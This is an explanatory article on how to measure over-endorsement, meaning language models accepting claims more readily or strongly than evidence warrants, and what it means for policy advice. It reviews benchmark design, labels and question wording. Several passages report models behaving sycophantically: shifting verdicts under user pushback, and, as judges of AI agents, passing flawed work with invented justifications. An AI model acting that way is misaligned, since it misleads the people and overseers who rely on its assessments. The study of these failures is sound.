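# Over-endorsement by language models: how to measure it and what it means for policy advice

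## What over-endorsement means

A language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, over-endorses when it accepts a claim, a recommendation or a piece of work more often, or more strongly, than the evidence warrants. The opposite error, under-endorsement, is rejecting a claim that the evidence supports, or withholding judgement on it. Both errors matter wherever people rely on a model's judgement of evidence, for instance when a ministry asks one whether a study supports a proposal.

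Thombs and colleagues (2020) compared US states from 2006 to 2017 and found that a larger share of income going to the poorest fifth of earners was associated with fewer deaths from drug overdoses. An official might give this paper to a model and ask whether it supports raising the national minimum wage to reduce overdose deaths. The model could easily answer yes. In *Sci2Pol*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for turning scientific papers into policy briefs, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a brief from the same paper, and the brief listed higher minimum wages among the policies that could reduce overdose risk.

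The study does not show that raising the minimum wage would reduce deaths. That conclusion also requires evidence that a higher minimum wage would raise the poorest fifth's share of income, and that the larger share itself reduces deaths, rather than something else that varies between states and years. Raising the minimum wage may still be a good idea, but the official asked what this paper supports, and a plain yes overstates what it shows.

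A model can go wrong about the same paper in other ways. It might accept a claim that the source contradicts, such as that states with more opioid prescriptions have fewer overdose deaths, when Thombs and colleagues found that they have more. It might accept a claim that the source doesn't address, such as that wider distribution of naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose, saves lives. That may well be true, but the study's data cover prescriptions, incomes, education and state economies, not naloxone. Or it might accept a claim that is stronger and broader than the study's actual finding, such as "raising the income share of the poorest fifth will cut overdose deaths in rich countries".

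Overstatement is the hardest of these errors to define, because a claim can go beyond its evidence in several ways. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) distinguishes scope, exclusivity and certainty. "In rich countries" overstates the scope of the overdose study, "will cut" overstates its certainty, and a claim that inequality is *the* cause of the epidemic would overstate its exclusivity. Overstatement is also a matter of degree. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a framework for detecting exaggeration in scientific papers, grades how proportionate a claim's strength is to the evidence instead of sorting claims into true and false. That is why the definition of over-endorsement includes "more strongly" as well as "more often".

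How a tester treats these partly true claims can decide the result. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models to answer clinical questions and back each claim with a word-for-word quotation from a medical guideline. A model judge (a language model that checks another model's output) then decided whether the quotations fully supported each claim, partially supported it, did not support it, or contradicted it. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 97.7% of claims had at least partial support, but only 37.1% had full support. Much of that gap came from badly chosen quotations rather than bad claims, since a second search of the same guideline sections raised the fully supported share to 85.1%. Still, based on the original quotations, the share of claims reported as "supported" would be either 37% or 98%, depending on whether partial support counted.

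The strict convention is the useful one for policy advice. Under it, a claim counts as supported only if the evidence bears out all of it at the strength stated, so an overstated claim counts as unsupported.

### Counting the errors

The simplest test for over-endorsement is claim verification, in which a model receives a claim and a source text and must say whether the text supports the claim. Each answer falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the text supports the claim and whether the model says it does.

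| | The evidence supports the claim | The evidence does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The model accepts it** | True positive | False positive (over-endorsement) |
| **The model does not accept it** | False negative (under-endorsement) | True negative |

Each basic error rate uses one column of this table. The false positive rate is the share of unsupported claims that the model accepts (false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives). The true negative rate is the share of those claims that it rejects, which is one minus the false positive rate. The false negative rate is the share of supported claims that it fails to accept (false negatives divided by the sum of false negatives and true positives).

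Suppose a test has 100 claims and the evidence supports exactly half of them. Two imaginary models take it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted (of 50) | 48 | 32 |
| Unsupported claims accepted (of 50) | 18 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 4% |
| True negative rate | 64% | 96% |
| False negative rate | 4% | 36% |

Both models judge 80 claims correctly, so they are equally accurate, but they would make very different advisers. Model A accepts 66 claims, and 18 of those, more than a quarter, lack proper support. Model B accepts 34, of which only 2 lack proper support, but it rejects 18 claims that an official could safely have used.

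Real models can have similar accuracy but lean towards opposite errors. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, gave six models 200 hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half fabricated, and asked which were truthful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 60.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 62.0%. But Claude accepted only 41% of the genuine reviews and 20% of the fakes, while R1 accepted 80% of the genuine reviews and 56% of the fakes. Both models date from early 2025, and their successors may lean differently. Spotting a fake review is not the same task as checking a claim against a source, but in both tasks similar accuracy can hide opposite errors. In the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B and Mistral-Large both score about 96% on scientific claims, but Gemma errs mostly towards acceptance and Mistral mostly towards rejection.

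Accuracy is even more misleading when nearly everything in the test should be accepted. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had models judge feedback that other models had written on students' faulty Python programs. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, yet would accept three quarters of the invalid feedback.

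### Sycophancy, hallucination and acquiescence

Over-endorsement is a verdict more favourable than the evidence allows. People often use three better-known terms for the same cases, but those terms describe the cause of a bad answer, while over-endorsement describes the result.

Sycophancy depends on the user's view. Suppose the official mentions having campaigned for a higher minimum wage for years, and the model replies that the overdose study supports the policy. A colleague who opposes the policy then asks about the same paper, and the model replies that it does not. Both answers are sycophantic, but only the first is over-endorsement, because the second is correct. If the evidence did support a claim, a user hostile to it could lead the model to under-endorse it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines sycophancy broadly as agreeing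 with users even when agreement is not warranted, and notes that researchers have measured it by agreement with false claims, support for users' political opinions, and endorsement of what users did in personal quarrels. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, found that the word also covers excessive praise and withholding criticism, and has no consistent definition. Two "sycophancy scores" may therefore measure different things. If the official neither states nor hints at an opinion, a model that wrongly says the study supports the policy is over-endorsing without being sycophantic, at least in the narrow sense.

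Acquiescence, a term from survey research, is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. An acquiescent model would answer "yes" to both "Do you agree that this contract clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this contract clause is valid?" Language models do not necessarily share this human habit. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put questions of this kind to five models and found that in English they leaned towards "no", in most cases even where "no" meant agreement. A model that leans towards "no" can still over-endorse, because answering "no" to "Is anything wrong with this claim?" accepts the claim.

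Hallucination means inventing content, whereas a model that is checking someone else's claim can over-endorse it without making anything up. Invention becomes possible when the model writes freely and supplies the claims itself. Wu and colleagues give the example of a brief that Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote about a paper on paying for technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The brief recommended public or cooperative ownership of those technologies and a switch from carbon taxes to progressive income taxes, neither of which the paper proposes. The boundary is not always this clear. Wu and colleagues also count profit caps as an invention, but the brief that human experts wrote on the same paper discusses profit caps as a measure with a trade-off, so that item is at most an overstatement. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* draws the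 line differently and treats overclaiming as one type of hallucination.

These errors can occur together. In one condition of the hotel-review experiment, Jittham had the user contradict every verdict and ask the model to reconsider. The share of "truthful" verdicts rose in all six models, by between 4 and 15 percentage points, even in GPT-4.1, which had started at 92.5%. Deference alone should have lowered the share in a model that had mostly answered "truthful", so pressure from the user seems to have added to an existing readiness to believe. The size of the effect is doubtful, though. By Jittham's counts, the right answers that models abandoned outnumbered the wrong ones they corrected by about 13 percentage points on average, which should have lowered accuracy by the same amount, but the reported fall is 6.3 points.

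Over-endorsement can also come with invented reasons. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) used models to check whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had completed jobs such as putting the cheapest opaque phone case in an online shopping basket. In their example, the checking model passed a flawed attempt and generated a chain of reasoning to justify the verdict, which would have falsely reassured a reader who relied on the explanation.

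A model can also over-endorse a source after noticing its flaw. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes a public-health estimate in which Claude Opus 4.5 noted that one forecaster's very high validation score, a correlation of 0.97, "could reflect overfitting", meaning that the forecaster's statistical model might have fitted the noise in its data. Claude then gave that forecaster the most weight and cited the 0.97 as a reason. In the same study, models emphatically rejected such statistics when shown them alone and told to review them. So a model that can identify a flaw may still endorse the source when its task is to produce an answer.

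### Where the term comes from

This sense of "over-endorsement" comes from an appendix analysis in a September 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues. They had language models label claims about scientific papers, and policy implications drawn from them, as "support" or "contradict", then divided the false positive rate by the false negative rate. They wrote that a high ratio indicates a tendency to over-endorse.

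Their measure is narrower than the definition at the head of this section. It has only two labels, so it counts accepted claims that the paper contradicts but leaves out claims that the paper doesn't address or that overstate a real finding. The minimum-wage question would fit neither label. The ratio also shows whether a model is more prone to wrongly accept or wrongly reject claims, but not how often it does either. A model that accepts 2% of contradicted claims and rejects 1% of supported ones has the same ratio as a model that accepts 40% and rejects 20%.

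Other researchers have described much the same behaviour under other names, usually without referring to one another's terms. Andrade and colleagues use "agreement bias" for a model's tendency to over-validate an agent's behaviour. Jain and colleagues use "agreeableness bias" for a high rate of recognising good work combined with a low true negative rate. Neither term requires a user with an opinion, so both are closer to over-endorsement than to sycophancy. By contrast, *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* uses "yes-bias" for sycophancy in mathematics, as when a model "solves" a problem whose premises contradict each other.

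"Truth-bias" is a tendency to believe a statement whether or not it is true. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) takes the term from research on human lie detection. Jittham measures it as the share of all statements that a model calls truthful, so an unbiased judge scores 50% when half the statements are truthful. But if 90% of the statements were truthful, a judge who made no mistakes would score 90% and wrongly appear biased. The false positive rate avoids this problem because it is calculated only from claims that should be rejected.

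## Choosing the claims, the evidence and the answer labels

A false positive rate depends on which unsupported claims the test contains. If those claims are easy to reject, almost any model will look cautious. Readers can better judge whether to trust the rate if they know who wrote the claims, how much of the source the model saw, who decided on the right answers, and which answers the model could give.

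The three verification tasks in *Sci2Pol* show different ways to choose claims, evidence and answer labels. Wu and colleagues started from 85 papers, mostly on energy, climate and health, whose authors had also published a policy brief on the same work. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did much of the item-writing. Thirteen models took each task, and two human evaluators answered 25 randomly chosen items from each.

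| | Task 16: scientific claims | Task 17: scientific claims from older datasets | Task 18: policy implications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 850 | 1,000 | 700 |
| What the model reads | One or two paragraphs of a paper | An abstract | The whole paper |
| Source of the supported claims | o3 | Datasets with human labels | Briefs by the papers' own authors |
| Source of the unsupported claims | o3 | The same datasets | o3, reversing the briefs' implications |
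| Correct answers, thirteen models | 89% to 99% | 54% to 61% | 86% to 98% |
| Correct answers, two people | 100% and 100% | 84% and 92% | 100% and 100% |

### Where the claims come from

For Task 16, o3 read each paper and produced ten items. For each, it copied a passage of results word for word and wrote a one-sentence finding to go with it. Five findings had to follow from their passages. The other five had to sound plausible but contain an error, such as reversing cause and effect, generalising too far, or inferring something beyond the evidence. The prompt's instructions were to make the difference "subtle and challenging".

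This is a sensible method, since plausible mistakes are the ones that matter in practice. But when one model writes both the true and the false claims, the wording may reveal which are which. If o3 tended to put words like "all" or "proves" in its false findings, a model could reject them without understanding the passage. A quick check is to run the test once without the passages. If models still do much better than chance, they can infer answers from the claims alone.

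The supported claims in Task 18 are the policy implications that the researchers listed in their briefs. o3 made the unsupported claims by rewriting each implication to express the opposite meaning "as clearly and thoroughly as possible". Reversing sensible advice usually makes it silly. For example, a brief on battery production in Europe recommends creating predictable conditions for industry, and a model can reject a call for unpredictable conditions without reading the paper. Task 18 therefore tests whether a model notices reversed advice. We learn little from it about how models handle reasonable recommendations that a paper doesn't establish, like the minimum-wage one.

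The "support" labels in Task 18 can also conflict with its instructions. Wu and colleagues gave this label to every implication in a brief because it came from the paper, but the model is told to accept only what clearly follows from the results. In the example they print, the battery study concludes that its findings highlight the urgency of "strong industrial policies". The study projects that European production will probably fall short of demand. That is a reason to want more production, but it doesn't show that industrial policy would deliver it. A model that rejected this implication would be scored as under-endorsing, even though it would be right by the strict convention.

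For Task 17, Wu and colleagues reused claims from three older datasets in *SciRIFF*. Wadden, Shi and colleagues (2024) built SciRIFF by converting 54 existing datasets into a common format, because they wanted to use up reliable human labels before turning to noisier synthetic data. One of the three is SciFact, described in *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which pairs about 1,400 expert-written claims with research abstracts. The other two concern COVID-19. For COVID-Fact, Saakyan and colleagues (2021) took true claims from Reddit and used a language model to alter them into false ones. The claims in HealthVer are rewritten answers to questions about the pandemic. The Reddit claims are closer to what people say, but the altered ones may contain the same kind of clues as o3's.

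Another approach is to generate claims from a database. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models*, built the CliniFact dataset by filling in a template from a registry of clinical trials. Each claim states that one treatment is superior, non-inferior or equivalent to another on some outcome, for example that cilostazol is non-inferior or equivalent to aspirin in the number of patients who have a first stroke. A program then labelled each claim based on whether the trial's result was statistically significant and whether the abstract linked to the trial reported its results or only gave background. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* also describes claims assembled from database entries about cancer mutations, but for these a curator picked the relevant passages from the full papers by hand.

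Templates make it easy to produce thousands of claims, but the label comes from the database, while the model judges the text. If a trial succeeded but its abstract never mentions the outcome in question, the label will be "supported" even though a careful reader would find no support for the claim in the abstract.

### How much the difficulty matters

Wu and colleagues worried that GPT-4o might have an advantage on items written by o3, since OpenAI made both. So they had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from another developer, write a second version of Task 16, and tested two models on each version.

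| | Items written by o3 | Items written by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.6% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 89.0% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both scored lower when a DeepSeek model wrote the items instead of o3, so o3's items hadn't specially favoured GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3's lead grew from 0.4 to 2.1 points, but that difference is within the margin of error.

The size of the drop matters more than the question of favouritism. Each model made roughly ten times as many errors when the item writer changed. GPT-4o lost 11.7 points, which is more than the 10.5 points separating the best and worst of the thirteen models on the original items. Saying that a model is 99% accurate at verifying scientific claims therefore means little without a description of those claims.

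Wu and colleagues conclude that R1's items are harder. They may well be, but the experts reviewed o3's items, and the paper reports no such review for R1's. If R1 mislabeled one item in ten, a perfect model would score only 90% on R1's version. The paper also gives only overall scores for the R1 items, so we can't tell whether the extra errors were mostly false acceptances or false rejections.

Task 17 is much harder for models than either version of Task 16, and it's not obvious why. The best of the thirteen models, Llama 3.3 70B, got 61.1%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 54.4%. The two people got 84% and 92%. They answered 25 items each, so a score of 84% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 65% to 94%. Even 65% is above the best model's score, so people probably do better than models on this task. The perfect human scores on Tasks 16 and 18 don't show the same, because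 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as low as 87%.

Something about the items, the labels or the scoring in Task 17 seems to be lowering every model's score, so the results don't necessarily show that models are bad at checking claims like these. Wadden, Shi and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 scored 84.3 on the SciFact part of their benchmark, measured by F1, which combines missed and mistaken labels. GPT-4o, a later model, got only 60.3% on Task 17. The two figures cover different mixtures of claims, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large, and models of very different ability all scored within seven points of one another.

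### Who checks the labels, and how many claims of each kind

Two political scientists from Wu and colleagues' own team independently reviewed every item in Task 16 and corrected three of the 850 labels. They found nothing to correct in Task 18. These results are reassuring but may overstate the labels' accuracy, because the reviewers were checking labels that o3 had already proposed, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to come up with one from scratch. The reported 100% agreement between reviewers also applies only to the items they accepted.

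CliniFact, whose claims were first labelled automatically, is an example of a rougher process. Human reviewers disagreed with one another on 9% of the test claims, and a senior reviewer decided those. The final labels matched the automatic ones on only 80% of the test claims. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues used the corrected labels for the test portion, but the rest of the dataset still has the automatic ones.

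For a new test, the safest procedure is to have at least two people label each claim without seeing the intended answer, and to publish how often their initial labels differed. These disagreements matter because a model's answer shouldn't count as a clear mistake if two experts can't agree on whether the paper supports the claim.

The number of claims in each class matters too. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* describes a test with ten true and ten false medical claims, balanced so that the researchers could calculate a model's accuracy on each kind. That balance is good practice, but with only ten false claims, one answer changes the false positive rate by ten percentage points. Task 16 has about 425 unsupported claims, so one answer changes the rate by about a quarter of a point.

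A balanced test also won't have the mix of claims that a model meets in use. Before trimming, CliniFact had 570 claims with supporting evidence, 415 with inconclusive evidence, and 8,196 whose abstract didn't contain enough information. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues cut the last group to 985. This doesn't bias the error rates for each class, but it means the overall accuracy isn't a forecast of how often the model will be right in use.

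### Why "support" and "contradict" are not enough

Every claim in Tasks 16 and 18, and in the example that Wu and colleagues print for Task 17, is labelled either "support" or "contradict". For many claims that a policymaker might ask about, the evidence does neither, as with naloxone and the overdose study.

A test with only these two labels can handle such unproven claims in three ways, each of which has a problem. If it leaves them out, the false positive rate doesn't cover them, so a model could reject every contradicted claim, accept every unproven one and still get a perfect score. If it includes them and applies the labels literally, neither label is correct. If it stretches "contradict" to cover them, the error rate doesn't distinguish misreading the source from failing to notice that the source doesn't address the claim.

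Task 16's instructions define "contradict" broadly, to cover any finding that misrepresents or exaggerates the passage or can't be derived from it. The test therefore covers overstated and unproven findings as well as direct contradictions, but there is no count of them and no separate error rate for each kind. Task 18 has a similarly broad definition, but this makes little difference because o3 wrote the task's unsupported items as plain opposites.

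The printed prompt for Task 17 gives the model only two options, "SUPPORT" if the abstract supports the claim and "CONTRADICT" if the abstract contradicts it. Two labels are enough for the prompt's COVID-19 example, in which the claim is that a particular mutation makes the coronavirus less infectious and the abstract reports that it makes the virus more infectious. But SciFact has a third class. *Retrieval augmented scientific claim verification* counts 332 supported, 173 refuted and 304 neutral claims in SciFact's training set. Wu and colleagues don't say whether Task 17 includes neutral claims or what a model should answer if it does. If it includes some without offering a third option, that would partly explain the low scores, though the two people's results suggest that it can't be the main reason.

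Two labels, "supported" and "not supported", would be enough to measure over-endorsement, as long as the test includes unproven and overstated claims and the tester records the type of each claim. A third label would also show whether a model rejected a claim for the right reason.

### A test with three labels

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C, November 2026) combined claims from SciFact and CliniFact into a set of 2,035, of which 858 were supported, 152 were contradicted, and 1,025 didn't have enough evidence in the source to decide. It tested three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on a laptop graphics card. All three are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results are less useful as a guide to current systems than as a lesson in test design, showing what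 a third label can reveal and how easily a test can go wrong in other ways.

For each claim, a search step ranked the sentences of the source abstract, mostly by similarity of meaning and partly by shared words, and gave the models only the top five. The prompt instructed them to use only those sentences and to watch for details such as numbers, units and qualifiers. They could answer "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence".

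The counts in the paper are enough to work out the error rates in this table.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproven claims accepted (of 1,025) | 179 (17%) | 65 (6%) | 35 (3%) |
| Contradicted claims accepted (of 152) | 57 (38%) | 32 (21%) | 2 (1%) |
| False positive rate (both groups together) | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| False negative rate (of 858 supported) | 18% | 26% | 37% |
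| Accuracy | 77% | 81% | 81% |

Mistral over-endorses much more than Qwen or Llama. Qwen errs in the opposite direction. It accepts hardly any claims it shouldn't, but it answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 289 of the 858 supported claims. Llama also tends to be cautious, though it still accepts about a fifth of the contradicted claims. Llama and Qwen have the same accuracy to the nearest point.

The third label, "unproven", matters most for Qwen. Of the 37 claims Qwen wrongly accepted, 35 were unproven and 2 were contradicted, so a test limited to supported and contradicted claims would have shown almost no over-endorsement by Qwen. Unproven claims also made up about three quarters of Mistral's false acceptances and two thirds of Llama's, partly because the test has so many of them.

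#### Why a second opinion made the scores worse

The researchers expected a second opinion to reduce mistakes, so they used a smaller classifier trained to judge whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. They kept the language model's answer when the classifier agreed with it and otherwise changed the answer to "Not Enough Evidence".

This lowered the scores of all three models. The study's main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, which gives the rare "Contradict" label as much weight as the others. It fell from 0.79 to 0.74 for Qwen, from 0.72 to 0.67 for Llama and from 0.64 to 0.60 for Mistral. The rule corrected 11 of Qwen's wrong answers but overturned 133 of its right ones. For Llama the numbers were 29 and 145, and for Mistral 77 and 178.

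The main reason is that the classifier was a poor partner. It was right about only 5% of the unproven claims, and called the rest either supported or contradicted. This came from how the researchers combined its judgements. The classifier looked at the five sentences one at a time and gave each a probability of supporting the claim, contradicting it or being neutral. The researchers weighted the sentences by relevance, added up the probabilities, and then compared support with contradiction, ignoring the neutral part:

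support score = total support ÷ (total support + total contradiction)

A score of at least 0.52 meant "Support", a score of 0.48 or less meant "Contradict", and only the narrow range in between meant "Not Enough Evidence". In one case the classifier rated the evidence 97% neutral. The remaining 3% slightly favoured support, which gave a score of 0.551 and a verdict of "Support".

The researchers left out the neutral part so that four irrelevant sentences wouldn't outweigh one good one. But they also chose this method and its threshold on a practice set of 166 SciFact claims that were all either supported or contradicted, so "Not Enough Evidence" was always a mistake. Such a set favors a classifier that never gives that answer, which means the two-label problem also arises earlier, when the method is chosen.

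When the two systems disagreed, the language model was right about three quarters of the time and the classifier about one time in eight. Most disagreements did no harm, because the language model had already answered "Not Enough Evidence" and the rule left that answer in place. The harm came from the other cases, where the language model had correctly accepted or rejected a claim and the classifier's wrong answer cancelled the correct one.

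The rule reduced over-endorsement even though the scores were lower. Requiring agreement can only remove acceptances. Going by the paper's precision and recall figures, Mistral's false positive rate fell from 20% to about 10%, and Llama's from 8% to about 4%. But Mistral now missed 38% of the supported claims instead of 18%, and Llama 42% instead of 26%. That trade-off could be worthwhile if a false acceptance is very harmful. It clearly wasn't for Qwen, where the rule prevented about ten false acceptances and lost about 120 correct ones.

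#### Problems with the claims themselves

The study took its contradicted claims only from SciFact, its unproven claims only from CliniFact, and its supported claims from both. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences between labels may therefore be differences between datasets. For example, Mistral accepted 38% of the contradicted claims and 17% of the unproven ones. Contradiction may be harder to spot, or SciFact's expert-written sentences may just be harder than CliniFact's templates.

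The researchers could have avoided some of this. SciFact includes unproven claims, but they removed 284 claims without annotated evidence because these had no label. They also removed the 383 CliniFact claims marked "inconclusive", where a trial had tested the claim and found no statistically significant effect. These inconclusive claims may be the most valuable in the dataset for policy advice. It's fairly easy to see that a background article doesn't report a trial's results, but harder to avoid saying that a treatment works when the article is about that treatment and the result was merely promising.

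Some of the under-endorsement may also come from the data rather than the models. For 94% of the practice claims, the five selected sentences included at least one annotated piece of evidence. For the other 6%, the model might have been right to answer that there wasn't enough evidence. And if CliniFact's uncorrected labels are as unreliable as the ones people checked, up to a fifth of them could be wrong. The three models were between 79% and 84% accurate on CliniFact, so label errors could account for a good part of their apparent mistakes.

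### A small set of claims about one paper

A better test would take all its kinds of claim from the same source, so that only the label changes. For example, Moinester and Stanhope (2024), in *Extending driver's licenses to undocumented immigrants*, studied about four million births to Mexican and Central American immigrants in the United States between 2008 and 2021. According to the abstract, which Wu and colleagues reprint, state laws giving undocumented immigrants access to driver's licences were associated with higher average birthweight and fewer babies of low birthweight. The laws were not associated with birthweight among babies of US-born white parents.

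| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Licence laws were associated with higher average birthweight among babies of Mexican and Central American immigrants. | Supported | The abstract reports this result. |
| Licence laws were associated with lower average birthweight among these babies. | Contradicted | This reverses the result. |
| Licence laws were associated with a similar increase among babies of US-born white parents. | Contradicted | The study found no association in this group. |
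| Licence laws helped pregnant immigrants get to medical appointments. | Unproven | It's a plausible explanation, but the abstract doesn't mention appointments. |
| Every state should let undocumented immigrants have driver's licences. | Unproven | This also depends on costs, other effects and values. |
| Licence laws increased average birthweight among babies of Mexican and Central American immigrants. | Overstated | The study found an association, and the claim makes it a cause. |
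| Licence laws were associated with better health among immigrants' children. | Overstated | The study measured birthweight in two groups of immigrants, not children's health in general. |

Only the first three claims would fit a test that used "support" and "contradict" literally. The first and sixth claims make the most informative comparison, since they differ by little more than "were associated with" and "increased". A model that accepts both isn't accounting for how strong the claim is. A tester would need many such pairs, from many papers, to measure this properly.

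The labels are based on the abstract alone, so a longer excerpt could change them. If the full paper has data on medical appointments, those data might support or contradict the fourth claim. Test designers should therefore decide what text the model will see before assigning the labels.

The abstract concludes that the findings "support the hypothesis" that extending legal rights to immigrants improves the next generation's health. Suppose the claim to be labelled is "Extending legal rights to immigrants improves their children's health". A labeller who relies on the authors' conclusion might call it supported, but it overstates the results, which show only an association between one legal right and one measure of health. A test of over-endorsement should base its labels on the results, because otherwise a model could get full marks for repeating the authors' overstatements.

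## Wording the question to separate agreement from a habit of saying yes

Even with good claims and labels, the wording of the question can distort the result. If a tester asks whether an abstract supports a claim and the model answers "yes", it may have accepted the claim. It may also favour the word "yes", or whichever option comes first, and would have given the same answer about any claim. One yes/no question can't separate these explanations. The standard control is to ask about the same claim in several ways, so that the right verdict stays the same while the word or letter that expresses it changes.

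### One claim, five questions

One example is the claim about driver's licences that presented an association as a cause: "Licence laws increased average birthweight among babies of Mexican and Central American immigrants."

| Version | Wording | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Does the abstract fully support this claim? Answer Yes or No. | No |
| Reversed | Does the abstract fully support this claim? Answer No or Yes. | No |
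| Opposite | Does the abstract fall short of fully supporting this claim? Answer Yes or No. | Yes |
| Neutral | Which is correct? A: The abstract fully supports this claim. B: The abstract does not fully support this claim. | B |
| Swapped | Which is correct? A: The abstract does not fully support this claim. B: The abstract fully supports this claim. | A |

Different habits leave different patterns of answers.

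| Plain | Reversed | Opposite | Neutral | Swapped | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | B | A | The model correctly rejects the claim. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A | B | The model accepts the claim, which is over-endorsement. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | B | A | The model favours the word "yes" but rejects the claim when that word isn't available. |
| No | No | No | A | B | The model favours the word "no" but accepts the claim when that word isn't available. |
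| Yes | No | Yes | A | A | The model picks whichever option comes first. |

A model that tends to answer "no" is the easiest to misjudge, because it over-endorses when it has to choose between two statements but seems careful when asked a plain yes-or-no question.

Real answers are rarely this tidy, so a tester needs many claims. A simple measure of the habit is then:

lean towards "yes" = share of "yes" to the question + share of "yes" to its opposite − 100%

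A consistent model has a lean of zero whether it accepts every claim or rejects every claim. A model that answers "yes" to 70% of the plain questions and 50% of the opposite ones has a lean of 20 points, because the two percentages add up to 120 instead of 100.

A test for a habit of saying "yes" should pair "Does the evidence support this claim?" with "Does the evidence fail to support this claim?" Negating the claim itself doesn't work, because the evidence may support neither the claim nor its negation. If a study finds only an association between licence laws and higher average birthweight, it doesn't show whether the laws increased birthweight. A careful model would answer "no" when asked whether the study supports the claim that they did, and "no" again for the claim that they didn't. A tester who expected opposite answers would mistake this for a habit of saying "no".

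Models can also be biased towards a particular answer letter. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes the simple precaution of randomising, for each question, whether A or B stands for the positive answer. This stops a bias towards one letter from consistently favouring one verdict.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied the question, the order of the options and the labels independently. The experiment put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 1.35 million trials. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had an apparent bias of −0.91 towards "no". Huang attributed −0.70 of this to the word itself, −0.21 to its position as the second option, and almost none to a preference for rejecting things.

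GPT-5.6-Luna, by contrast, had an apparent pull of only −0.08 on ordinary yes/no questions, so it would have passed a simple test with flipped questions. But when letters replaced "yes" and "no", it had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, and the effect persisted with other symbols. Something about the words "yes" and "no" had presumably masked it. To detect this, a tester has to ask both the plain and the opposite question with letters as answers, and vary separately which letter means "yes" and which option comes first. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so Huang measured consistency rather than accuracy, but the same design would work for claims with known labels.

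### Do models lean towards "no"?

Braun ran the most direct test of acquiescence, on legal texts. Seven of the nine tasks were in English, such as deciding whether a sentence defines a term or whether a contract clause limits liability. One German task asked whether consumer contract clauses were void, and one Polish task asked whether clauses were unfair. There were about 7,600 items, each with five wordings:

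- Neutral: "What kind of clause is this?", with two named options such as "Valid" and "Void"
- Yes/no: "Is this clause valid?"
- Agreement: "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Negated agreement: "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Disagreement: "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

If the models were acquiescent, they should have answered "yes" to "Do you agree?" more often than they chose the matching option in the neutral wording. In English, all five did so less often. This table gives the share of answers that amounted to "yes" or the matching option, calculated from the counts in Braun's main table. That answer was correct for about 49% of the items.

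| English wording | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (first option) | 86% | 80% | 88% | 52% | 63% |
| Yes/no ("yes") | 59% | 38% | 71% | 37% | 37% |
| Agreement ("yes") | 67% | 42% | 75% | 38% | 42% |
| Negated agreement ("yes") | 75% | 49% | 80% | 42% | 47% |
| Disagreement ("no") | 41% | 22% | 47% | 8% | 43% |

The experiment shows that wording matters a lot, but Braun's case for a general tendency to answer "no" in English is weaker than it looks, for two reasons.

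All five models chose the first option too often in the neutral wording used as the baseline, so some of the apparent move towards "no" may be that error shrinking. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma still answered "yes" too often after the wording changed. Braun always named the same option first, so we can't tell whether position caused the error.

The neutral options also didn't always cover every clause. For liability clauses they were "Cap" and "Uncapped", but a clause that doesn't mention liability is neither. Half of the 1,246 clauses specified a cap. GPT-4o answered "Cap" for 1,226 of them, but "yes" for only 214 when asked whether the clause specified a cap.

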